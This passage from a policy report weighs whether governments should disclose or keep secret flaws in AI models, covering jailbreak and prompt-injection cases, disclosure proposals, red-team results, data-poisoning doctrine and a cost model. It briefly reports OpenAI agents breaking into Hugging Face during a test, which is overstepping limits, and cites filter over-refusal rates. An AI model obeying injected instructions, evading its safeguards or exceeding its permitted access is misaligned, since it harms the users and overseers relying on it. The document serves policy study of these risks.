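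The CNAS proposal also has no appeals process like the Charter's, which goes to the National Security Council, so it is unclear who would decide if CAISI and the NSA disagreed about a jailbreak. Developers couldn't challenge a grade they thought was too high, but the Charter doesn't give vendors that right either.

The CNAS plan also lacks a presumption in favour of disclosure. CNAS wants the process to "authorize" publication, which implies that a jailbreak stays confidential until officials agree to release it. That is a sensible default for a working prompt until there is a fix, but telling the developer carries much less risk than publishing it. The plan could add, in a sentence or two, a presumption that officials tell the developer at once and the public later.

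CNAS was responding to the Fable 5 dispute, which was about severity rather than secrecy. It describes its plan as a way to diagnose a threat and leaves the decisions to the government. The plan's omissions are serious only if officials treat it as a replacement for equities review.

Its axes also fit jailbreaks better than other model flaws. A prompt injection that makes a bank's assistant forward invoices reveals no dangerous knowledge, so it would score low on the unlocks axis even if it leaked all the bank's files. A process for all model flaws would need separate measures for stolen data and for hidden behaviour that nobody has triggered yet.

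### A clearinghouse outside government

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave would give the main role to an independent organisation. Barton-Cooper works at MATS Research, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Their August 2026 article in AI Frontiers is about outside researchers who find a jailbreak and have nowhere safe to report it.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, because a company that records a risk creates evidence that a plaintiff could use to show negligence. They don't show that this happened at xAI, and having too few staff to answer reports would explain the silence just as well.

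The non-disclosure agreements in developers' reporting programmes can be very broad. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer and finding. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. A researcher who finds that the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model may therefore be unable to warn the competitor. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often against criteria they don't publish, and a company that promotes its safeguards has a reason to understate how serious the flaws are.

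Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow these agreements now, so that researchers can notify governments and other affected companies. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's grade. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so.

In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would accept reports year-round from researchers whose identities it had checked. It would grade each jailbreak against one standard, then tell every affected developer and the "relevant government entities" at the same time. Everyone would keep the jailbreak confidential for a limited time while the developers worked on a fix. The researcher could then publish and collect a bounty funded by the developers, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each company took.

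Both men find jailbreaks as part of their work, and Gleave's organisation could gain business from such a system. But the work also gives them first-hand knowledge of how companies respond to reports. They model their proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Its 2025 advisory shows it is willing to handle at least some jailbreaks.

A tool for sending reports of AI flaws already exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53, so a researcher whose jailbreak worked on four companies' models might have to describe it in four different ways.

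FLARE-AI is a free reporting form for AI flaws, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. When a reporter names the affected model, the software identifies which developers, incident databases and coordinators should receive the report. The reporter can then send it to all of them, including the CERT Coordination Center, or download it and send it independently. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try prototypes on real flaws the researchers had found earlier.

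Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by keeping no copies of reports, but a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and tracks whether they are fixed would have to keep copies.

### Letting an independent panel decide what is a flaw

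A clearinghouse still needs a way to tell a flaw from an ordinary mistake, since every model makes mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes defining a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer would set these out in a model card, a document that describes the model's purpose and known limits.

For example, a company might promise that its image generator produces only pictures safe for children. A teacher who got violent pictures from it would submit the prompts and the results. The company could reject the report if the pictures didn't break the promise, or if the teacher had picked out a few unrepresentative failures. The teacher could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the company's confidential data before ruling. If the report succeeded, software would rerun the prompts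 on later versions, because a flaw that disappears from one version can return in the next.

This gives the finder an appeal, which neither the Charter nor the CNAS plan does. The obvious weakness is that developers write their own model cards, so a company could escape most reports by declaring that its model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by requiring developers to add a use to their cards once enough people have adopted it. They also admit that model cards have no standard form. They planned to test the system at the hacking conference DEF CON, with real developers answering the reports and independent experts settling disputes.

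The panel would suit jailbreaks well, because a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests has made a fairly clear promise. It would be of little use in an equities case, because it hears disputes between a finder who wants recognition and a company that denies the flaw. An agency that wants to exploit a flaw would prefer that the company never learn of it.

### Flaws that intelligence agencies want to keep

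The NSA is an awkward choice to help run a process for jailbreaks because it might want to use some of them. Under the CNAS plan, it would receive working attacks from outside researchers and test results showing which other models the attacks worked on. It would also help decide when to tell the public about them.

A defender of the plan could reply that the NSA already runs the secretariat of the equities process, and that its staff have the necessary clearances and hacking expertise. A researcher who had signed no secrecy agreement could also go directly to the developer, so the NSA couldn't suppress the finding. These are reasonable answers, but the NSA's role as secretariat is easier to accept because ten departments and agencies sit on the board it serves. It would be safer for CAISI to receive the reports and consult the NSA when necessary. If an amended Charter barred agencies from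 exploiting developers' confidential reports, the same rule could cover the reports sent to CAISI.

The independent clearinghouse has a smaller version of the same problem. If it told government bodies and developers at the same time, an intelligence agency could use the jailbreak until the developers fixed it. The clearinghouse's managers could reduce this risk by sending reports only to CAISI, but they couldn't control where CAISI sent them.

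The more serious objection is that a clearinghouse learns only what people choose to report. An NSA analyst who finds a jailbreak in a foreign ministry's chatbot has no duty to tell the clearinghouse. State law does little to make even developers report. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require companies to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that these laws arguably didn't cover even the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. A newly found jailbreak that had hurt nobody would fit the definition even less.

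One answer is that a good clearinghouse would make secret jailbreaks less useful. If many more researchers looked for jailbreaks and reported them, one researcher might independently find the analyst's jailbreak, and the developer would fix it without knowing the NSA had it. This would help only with flaws that others are likely to find, and the ministry's chatbot might be a private system that no outside researcher can test.

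Congress or the president could instead require agencies to report the model flaws they find. The intelligence agencies would ask for exceptions, and somebody would have to weigh the NSA's reasons for keeping a particular jailbreak secret against the Treasury's reasons for disclosing it. An independent clearinghouse couldn't do this, because its staff would need access to secret operations and the authority to overrule the NSA. CAISI could test and grade the jailbreak, but a body much like the Equities Review Board would have to decide whether to disclose it.

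## Whether a disclosed model flaw can be fixed

The case for telling a model's developer about a jailbreak depends on what the developer can do about it. Developers of ordinary software can usually write a patch, and the Charter's drafters expected vendors to do so. In *Securing AI*, published eight months before ChatGPT's release, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) predicted that fixes for machine learning systems would be slow and incomplete, and that responsibility for security would shift from vendors to users. Developers have since blocked some reported jailbreaks within weeks, but the fixes have been about as incomplete as Lohn and Hoffman predicted.

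### Why a learned boundary is inexact

A model learns which requests to refuse from examples, not from a written list of forbidden requests. Its refusals therefore lack the exact test of a password check, which accepts an entry only if it matches what the system has stored.

ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an explainer from an American policy group, illustrates this with a model that tells cats from dogs by the pointiness of their ears and the shape of their pupils. Each animal is a point on a graph, and training draws a line between the cats and the dogs. An unusual dog may fall on the wrong side, and someone trying to fool the model can alter a picture until it crosses the line. A real photograph has millions of numbers instead of two, so there are far more ways to push it across the line.

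The boundary between requests a chatbot answers and requests it refuses has the same weakness. People can word a request in endless ways, and training covers only a tiny fraction of them. A developer that finds the chatbot answering a dangerous request can add that request to the training data to teach it to refuse. But the chatbot may then also refuse similar requests that are harmless, and the boundary remains untested for very different requests.

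More examples would not settle every case, because the wording of a request doesn't always show whether it is harmful. A programmer who maintains a piece of code and a thief who wants to exploit it might both ask a model, in the same words, to find the code's worst bug and prove that the bug is real. A filter based only on the text has to allow both requests or block both. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 exploited this overlap.

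Prompt injection depends on a different boundary, between the user's instructions and text that the user only wanted the model to read. An email that says "please send the invoice to our new address" could be a normal message to the user or an attempt to instruct the model. The model has to infer which from context, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### Retraining, filters, account controls and withdrawal

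Retraining a large model on corrected data can cost so much that developers prefer to leave a flaw unfixed. Lohn and Hoffman report that OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3, an early language model, and left it alone because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

A developer can instead give a finished model further training on attacks paired with the right refusals. This can stop related attacks as well as the ones in the training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also refused at high rates in fixed jailbreak tests where half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. The improvement came in a new model, about eight weeks after OpenAI published Sol's system card.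 A small drawback was that the share of harmless biology questions wrongly refused in one test rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

A developer can change a filter on requests or answers without altering the main model, so this is the usual quick repair. Anthropic had a new filter ready for Fable 5 in under three weeks. Four private firms began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, states that the company had dealt with all their findings before launch.

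A new filter can work very well against a known attack. With all the safeguards switched on, the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found for GPT-5.6 at first solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises. After further changes, it solved none. ARI calculates that five layers of defence, each of which stops 90% of attacks, would together let through only 0.001%, a calculation that assumes the layers fail independently. But filters trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so an attack that gets past one is more likely to get past the next.

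Filters probably hinder legitimate users more than any other repair except withdrawing the model. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and admits that they get in the way of harmless work. Defenders often need a small demonstration attack to find out whether a bug matters. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the looser settings available through a programme for approved defenders.

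Account controls act on the user. OpenAI can watch a suspicious account more closely, put it on stricter settings or ban it, all without retraining the model. This can stop one person from using any jailbreak, even one the company has never seen, but every jailbreak still works for everyone else. OpenAI calls these controls "a coarse tool" and expects to flag some defenders by mistake. A patient attacker can spread the work over several accounts or steal a trusted one. Account controls are nearly useless against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

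Withdrawing a hosted model stops every attack on it at once, but also blocks all legitimate use, as when Fable 5's users lost access for nearly three weeks. A developer can instead withhold only the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for example, initially planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work.

### How well the repairs have held

The best evidence that filters can work comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the company's filters by paying outsiders to attack them. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it worked on more than five questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it worked on all eight and drew out at least half the detail that an unprotected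 model would give.

| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter first, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| A first check on the model's internal activity, then a stronger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

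The last row of the table is Anthropic's January 2026 result, from over 1,700 hours of attacks. Better safeguards don't always mean more refusals. The final version had fewer known flaws per thousand attempts than the first, and it refused less ordinary traffic.

But the January result proves less than it seems to. The attackers found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or two if the final version had been no stronger than the one before it. A bigger limitation is that the result depends on the attackers' skill. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks in the third version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The paid attackers had found none in that version, so a zero in the table means only that they did not succeed.

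The British institute's results suggest the opposite. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that CNAS describes, AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its July release. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

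OpenAI let AISI's testers read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and showed them immediately which attempts the filters had caught. Ordinary attackers lack these advantages and would probably have needed longer. Even so, the repeated rounds are the clearest public evidence that blocking one jailbreak doesn't remove the weakness behind it.

The two sets of results can be reconciled because they concern different subjects. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with a nerve agent, so a developer can refuse broadly without annoying many customers. Many programmers need help finding bugs, so broad refusals there would annoy far more. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours to find, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. A government can therefore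 expect a more lasting fix when it reports a weapons jailbreak than when it reports a hacking jailbreak.

Repairs have also made jailbreaks harder to find. Davies, who works at UK AISI, described models whose resistance to jailbreaks rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. AISI still jailbroke every system it tested. Davies found only a weak connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and credited the gains to engineering effort. If he is right, a developer that acts on good reports will do better than one that waits for its models to become more capable.

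OpenAI's system card for Astra, published in September, suggests that fixes for known attacks last. None of the company's old hacking jailbreaks produced a working exploit that met the test's standard when tried on the new model. Four private firms also found no serious new jailbreak. But OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company then added defences against them. Most of these results come from OpenAI, which sells the model.

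SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, measured the trade-off in a separate test. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The risk from prompt injection depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The security firm Gray Swan used attacks it had already collected to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but sending 15 emails costs almost nothing, and a bank would not accept an 8.5% chance that one of them could take over its assistant. The bank would do better to limit what the assistant can do than to wait for a model that resists every attack.

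### Fix rates for ordinary bugs in AI software

Developers don't always fix conventional bugs either. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, found that 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating remained unfixed after disclosure. Maintainers had fixed 99.7% of the flaws in other open-source software. At first sight, these figures suggest that AI flaws are unusually hard to fix.

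The sample doesn't support that conclusion. Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 reports from huntr, a website that pays people for finding bugs in open-source projects. The most common flaws in the AI projects were familiar coding mistakes, such as letting an attacker read files outside the permitted folder or failing to check a user's permissions. A programmer can fix these without retraining a model, so the figures provide almost no evidence about jailbreaks.

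The comparison is also weak. The AI reports date mostly from September 2023 to February 2025, whereas the others date from September 2021 to September 2023, so maintainers of the other projects had longer to fix the flaws. Huntr also changed owners and began to specialise in AI in 2023, which may have changed the kinds of project covered and the incentives for fixing flaws. Ayala and Garcia attribute the gap to the difficulty of writing patches for AI software, but they didn't test this explanation against the others. They present the results as preliminary.

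The study shows that reporting a bug to a maintainer does not guarantee a fix, even when the fix is technically simple. The AI projects took an average of 86 days just to review a report. An agency that discloses an infrastructure flaw in a small open-source project may therefore wait longer for a repair than one that reports a jailbreak to OpenAI, even though the infrastructure flaw is far easier to remove completely.

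### Hosted models and open-weight models

Repairing a hosted model removes two of the concerns about disclosure in the Charter. Users don't need to install the patch, and attackers can't reverse-engineer it to find the original flaw because they never receive it. Attackers can only send new requests and see what has changed.

A fix for one version of a model may not work on another. Lohn and Hoffman noted that many machine learning systems are tailored to particular users, so a flaw or a fix may apply to one copy but not another. OpenAI has to train the filters that monitor a model's internal activity separately for each model. A company that fixes its flagship model may therefore need to repeat the work for its cheaper ones.

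Most of the repairs fail for open-weight models because the developer can't change existing copies. An operator who wants dangerous answers won't install a filter, and the developer has no account to suspend. Taking down the download page doesn't remove the copies people already have. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

The value of disclosing a flaw depends on whether the person running the model wants it fixed. Someone who jailbreaks his own copy of a model to get help with a weapon does not want the flaw fixed. He may not need the jailbreak either, since he can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Telling the developer about the flaw will at best improve the next model. In a prompt injection, by contrast, the operator is the likely victim. He has good reason to install a newer version or cut off the assistant's access to payments,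 but he will not know to do so unless someone tells him about the flaw.

Lohn and Hoffman predicted that responsibility would pass to users, and they were right about these operators. They compared unpatchable models to software that its maker no longer supports, such as Windows XP, which left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017. The prediction fits hosted chatbots poorly, because their users can't see the filters or retrain the weights, and the developers still do most of the work.

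### What disclosure achieves without a fix

According to Lohn and Hoffman, Britain does not disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because it reasons that fixing one flaw would not make such software more secure. They warned that similar reasoning could leave many users of machine learning unaware of their risks. An official who applied it strictly could keep every jailbreak secret, since every model would still have others after one was fixed.

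AISI's own results are good evidence against the British argument. Raising the effort needed for a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours would deter many casual attackers, even though it did not make any model secure. The argument is stronger for an open-weight model that its developer has abandoned, because nobody is left to make even a partial repair. Users of that model could still benefit from a warning.

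Warning users about a flaw lets them reduce the harm themselves, for instance by requiring a person's approval before an email assistant sends money. Lohn and Hoffman wanted disclosures to inform users as well as vendors, and to include working attacks more often, partly because attacks on machine learning seldom worked well outside the laboratory. Informing users still makes sense, but the advice about working attacks is now less sound, at least for jailbreaks.

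Some jailbreaks make a model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two that cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. But with blocking switched off, the best jailbreak OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected its hacking score, which was 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Publishing an attack like that before a repair exists would be dangerous. The attack's text should go only to the developer. A warning to users can describe the risk and the precautions without it.

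Disclosure also helps a developer monitor attacks it can't yet block. Once it knows what an attack looks like, it can watch for similar requests, examine the accounts that sent them and put the riskiest accounts on stricter settings. It can also keep the attack as a test for later models, as OpenAI does with its collection of old jailbreaks. Monitoring is only possible if the developer runs the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model can use the report to test its next release, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

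Finally, a report can help people decide whether to deploy a model at all. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. Customers can make similar decisions without waiting for the developer to find a fix. For example, a ministry that learns an assistant obeys hidden instructions can keep it away from confidential files or choose not to buy it.

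## Whether a government gains by keeping a model flaw secret

An intelligence agency loses something by telling a developer about a flaw only if the agency had a use for it. A flaw in a phone is obviously useful because it can let a spy read what is on the phone. The uses of a flaw in an AI model are less obvious, and some model flaws would be nearly useless to a spy.

### What an agency could do with a model flaw

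*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes three kinds of effect that an attack on a machine learning system can have. It can cause mistakes, such as a weapon misidentifying its target or a surveillance system overlooking a vehicle. It can extract information. For example, an attacker who records enough of a model's answers can build a close copy of the model, or may learn whether a particular person's records were in the training data. It can also slow the system down or stop it. A military could use any of these against a rival's AI-run surveillance or targeting.

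Lohn wrote before companies gave chatbots access to mailboxes and other tools. Prompt injection is now probably the model flaw with the most intelligence value, because a model that follows instructions in a stranger's text may disclose the files it can read. A planted instruction might also make a rival's hacking agent abandon its target. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, suggests that hijacking an agent is realistic even when a leading company has tried to prevent it.

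A jailbreak is worth much less to a spy. It gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but it doesn't give the user access to anyone else's files. An agency that wants unrestricted help with hacking can ask a developer for a model with fewer safeguards, or download an open-weight model and retrain it. A jailbreak might still get a rival's chatbot to reveal something its operator had told it to withhold. But the NSA could more easily get what many publicly alarming jailbreaks offer by other means.

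### What governments have said about attacking AI

The most detailed public doctrine is Chinese. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes how the People's Liberation Army trains for "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 its newspaper, PLA Daily, recommended attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together. The attacks on algorithms include inputs designed to exploit a model's weak spots. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers also lists backdoors and polluted data as available techniques.

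In one exercise in the Gobi Desert, a commander set out decoy guns and false signs of troops. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys. Firing revealed the positions of that side's guns, and it lost more than half of its firing units. The exercise is documented, but it is weak evidence that China keeps model flaws secret, because armies used decoys long before AI and no vendor could eliminate decoy guns with a patch.

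American officials have been vaguer. General Timothy Haugh, then head of both Cyber Command and the NSA, promised to "counter AI threats and exploit emerging opportunities", according to MeriTalk, which could mean many things. GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats* lists capabilities for military operations among the priorities of Cyber Command's AI task force, but doesn't specify whether those operations would target AI. In a July talk, published as *7.24 Katherine Sutton Transcript* (2026), the Pentagon cyber official Katherine Sutton said the United States should protect its AI systems before adversaries can exploit them. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 includes a promise to use the full range of offensive cyber operations, according to the law firm Sidley, but it isn't specific to AI.

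The Pentagon has at least paid for research into such attacks. According to the Washington Times (2023), Alvaro Velasquez, a programme manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said he had funded work that completely bypassed a language model's guardrails. He called these models "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend".

Other Americans have proposed going further. C4ISRNET's opinion article *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) called for a doctrine of AI countermeasures that would include polluting China's language models. Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer giving his personal view, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of rival military AI under its legal authority for covert action. He warned that rivals could retaliate in kind, that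 American systems are particularly exposed because they rely on open and commercial data, and that a rival might blame the United States if a corrupted weapon killed civilians.

The word "offensive" can mislead in this literature. Writing in The Cipher Brief, a former head of digital transformation at the CIA called for offensive capabilities as part of a counter-AI strategy, but meant teams that attack an organisation's own systems to test them.

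None of these sources documents a government exploiting a flaw in a rival's AI model. Any such operation would be secret, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. There is good evidence that militaries want to be able to attack AI, and it is reasonable to infer that some agency would want to keep some flaws secret. Any estimate of how many flaws agencies have kept secret, or what they gained by it, is conjecture.

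Lohn doubted that the United States would gain overall. He acknowledged the military and intelligence benefits but thought they often don't outweigh the drawbacks, because the United States is among the countries that stand to gain the most from AI and to lose the most if it is insecure. He suggested that the country might do better to promote norms of restraint, especially for civilian systems, which might also help it recruit AI researchers. Lohn recognised that restraint wouldn't stop China from attacking American models, so his argument better supports fixing flaws that affect Americans than giving up every attack on purely military systems.

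### How long software flaws stay secret

Even a useful flaw loses its value as a secret once others find it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happens with ordinary software, and their figures are still standard.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records from 2002 to 2016 of more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of zero-day flaws. The records came from a private source they called BUSBY. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the initial discovery of the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They found no characteristic of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last.

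They also estimated how much of a stockpile other people would find and disclose. The median was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days, but 40% over all 14 years. The figures differ because they depend on how often the owner removes flaws that have become public.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 flaws that people had already reported and found that 12.7% had at least two independent finders. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures correct the paper's first version, which had counted some automatic duplicates and repeat reports from the same person as rediscoveries.

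The studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because their samples came from different sources. The flaws in RAND's sample came from people who built exploits for private use, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws, with different methods, from those who report bugs publicly. Herr and colleagues counted bugs that companies and outside researchers were looking for and reporting. The flaws an intelligence agency holds are probably more like those in RAND's sample.

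Neither study measured how often a hostile government finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what matters most for an equities decision. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figures, which show how often flaws became public. Herr and colleagues offer limited evidence from the Shadow Brokers leak, which exposed flaws the NSA had kept secret. Somebody else had already used one of the five serious flaws, and the vendor had patched it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues advise scepticism because outsiders don't know what share of the NSA's flaws leaked.

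AI tools may since have made rediscovery more common. In April 2026, Lang (2026), a Red Hat engineer, told an open-source security mailing list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same bugs before the agreed publication date. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs are now reported more than once. ROI AI (2026), an AI vendor, replied in the same discussion that it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and none had yet been called a duplicate.

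These are anecdotes from a few projects. If they are typical, an official who relies on the 2017 figures will overestimate how long a software flaw can stay secret. But more rediscovery doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. According to CyberScoop, the security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws.

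### How often people find the same model flaw

There seems to be no equivalent study of model flaws, partly because it's unclear what would count as finding the same flaw twice. Rediscovery is very rare if each wording of a jailbreak counts as a separate flaw. It makes more sense for an equities process to treat the technique as the flaw, and by that definition rediscovery is probably common.

The best evidence that others could find a flaw a government keeps secret comes from an AI Frontiers article by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Anyone else could try the same combinations, including people with bad intentions. The article cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian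 cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

Some model flaws are much harder to find. For example, the people Anthropic paid to attack its newest filters found only one high-risk flaw. A jailbreak that took an expert team months to find might stay secret for a long time, especially if the team used computing power or inside information that few others have.

Model flaws also carry over between models. In 2025, two jailbreak techniques worked on the services of seven companies. Lohn altered a picture of a university building so slightly that people would have trouble seeing the change, but an image recognition system classified it as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. He says the same techniques can fool many other systems at once, even if the attacker doesn't know which models they use. It is harder to make an unfamiliar system give one particular wrong answer, so carry-over is more useful for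 causing confusion than for precise control. An agency that keeps a flaw in a foreign system secret may therefore be leaving American systems exposed to it.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation, with invented numbers in arbitrary units of value, illustrates how these facts affect the decision. Let *v* be what the government gains each month from using the flaw, and *r* the chance each month that an adversary finds it. Let *h* be the harm the adversary would then do, and *f* the share of that harm that disclosure would prevent.

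Suppose *r* stays constant and the government stops benefiting once an adversary finds the flaw. This takes 1/*r* months on average, so the government gains *v*/*r* in total. The adversary then does harm *h*. If the government had told the developer at the start, the harm would have been only (1 − *f*) × *h*, so secrecy causes extra harm of *f* × *h*. Keeping the flaw pays only if *v*/*r* is greater than *f* × *h*, which is the same as:

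*v* > *f* × *r* × *h*

The right-hand side is the monthly cost of secrecy. The table compares it with a monthly gain of 10.

| Flaw | *r* | *h* | *f* | Monthly cost of secrecy | Better choice when *v* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server bug, rarely rediscovered | 0.005 | 500 | 0.95 | 2.4 | Keep |
| Same bug, often rediscovered | 0.05 | 500 | 0.95 | 23.8 | Disclose |
| Jailbreak | 0.5 | 200 | 0.3 | 30 | Disclose |

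The first row roughly matches the RAND figures, since a monthly chance of 0.5% adds up to about 5.8% over a year. RAND's average life of 6.9 years implies a higher chance, about 1.2% a month. That would raise the harm from secrecy to 5.7, but the government would still gain by keeping the bug secret. Once the monthly chance passes 2.1%, or a little over 22% a year, disclosure becomes the better choice. If AI tools have pushed rediscovery above that level, the government should disclose bugs like this one, even if it could once have justified keeping them secret.

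The jailbreak does less harm than the server bug, and disclosure prevents a much smaller share of that harm. Keeping the jailbreak secret would still do more harm than keeping the server bug secret, because an adversary would probably find the jailbreak within a couple of months. A government can gain more from a partial fix than from secrecy when others are likely to find the flaw soon.

The result depends heavily on *r*, which has no good estimate. If the jailbreak were as hard to find as the bug in the second row, with a 5% chance of being found each month, the loss from secrecy would be only 3 a month and the government would gain by keeping the jailbreak secret. On the other hand, 10 a month is a generous estimate of the gain from a jailbreak, since most jailbreaks offer a spy little.

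### What the calculation leaves out

When *f* is close to zero, secrecy does almost no harm, so under the formula it is better to keep the flaw secret however dangerous it is. But *f* should include the harm that users could prevent themselves after a warning, so it may not be close to zero even for an abandoned open-weight model that no developer will repair. With the other jailbreak numbers unchanged, disclosure is worthwhile if it prevents more than 10% of the harm, and a good warning might achieve that without any patch.

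The formula also treats everyone who finds the flaw as an adversary, but many people who look for jailbreaks are researchers or hobbyists. If only one finder in ten were hostile and the rest reported quietly to the developer, the monthly harm from keeping the jailbreak secret would fall from 30 to 3. But a hobbyist who posts the jailbreak on a public forum gives it to adversaries too, so counting only hostile finders would understate that harm.

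Real rediscovery rates change over time. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, according to Herr and colleagues. This may partly reflect how quickly Google fixes bugs, since nobody can rediscover a fixed bug in the latest version. Ablon and Bogart also found that exploits that others discovered often lost their secrecy within the first year. If secrets are most likely to get out early, the Charter's annual review comes too late for many of them.

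Developers often replace hosted models, which can remove a flaw by accident. This doesn't change the condition for keeping the flaw secret, because a replacement ends the government's gain and the public's risk at the same time. But the chance of replacement does matter if the government has to spend money before it can use the flaw. Ablon and Bogart found that building a working software exploit took a median of 22 days. A similar delay would use up more than a third of the life of a flaw that was likely to last only two months.

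Another difficulty is that *v* should be the value of this particular flaw, not of the whole operation. If an analyst could find another jailbreak within days, the agency would lose very little by disclosing the first one. As a rough guide to replacement costs, RAND estimated that keeping at least five ordinary cyber weapons working would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. The range is wide partly because it is uncertain how long flaws last. A jailbreak built from public techniques would presumably cost far less to replace.

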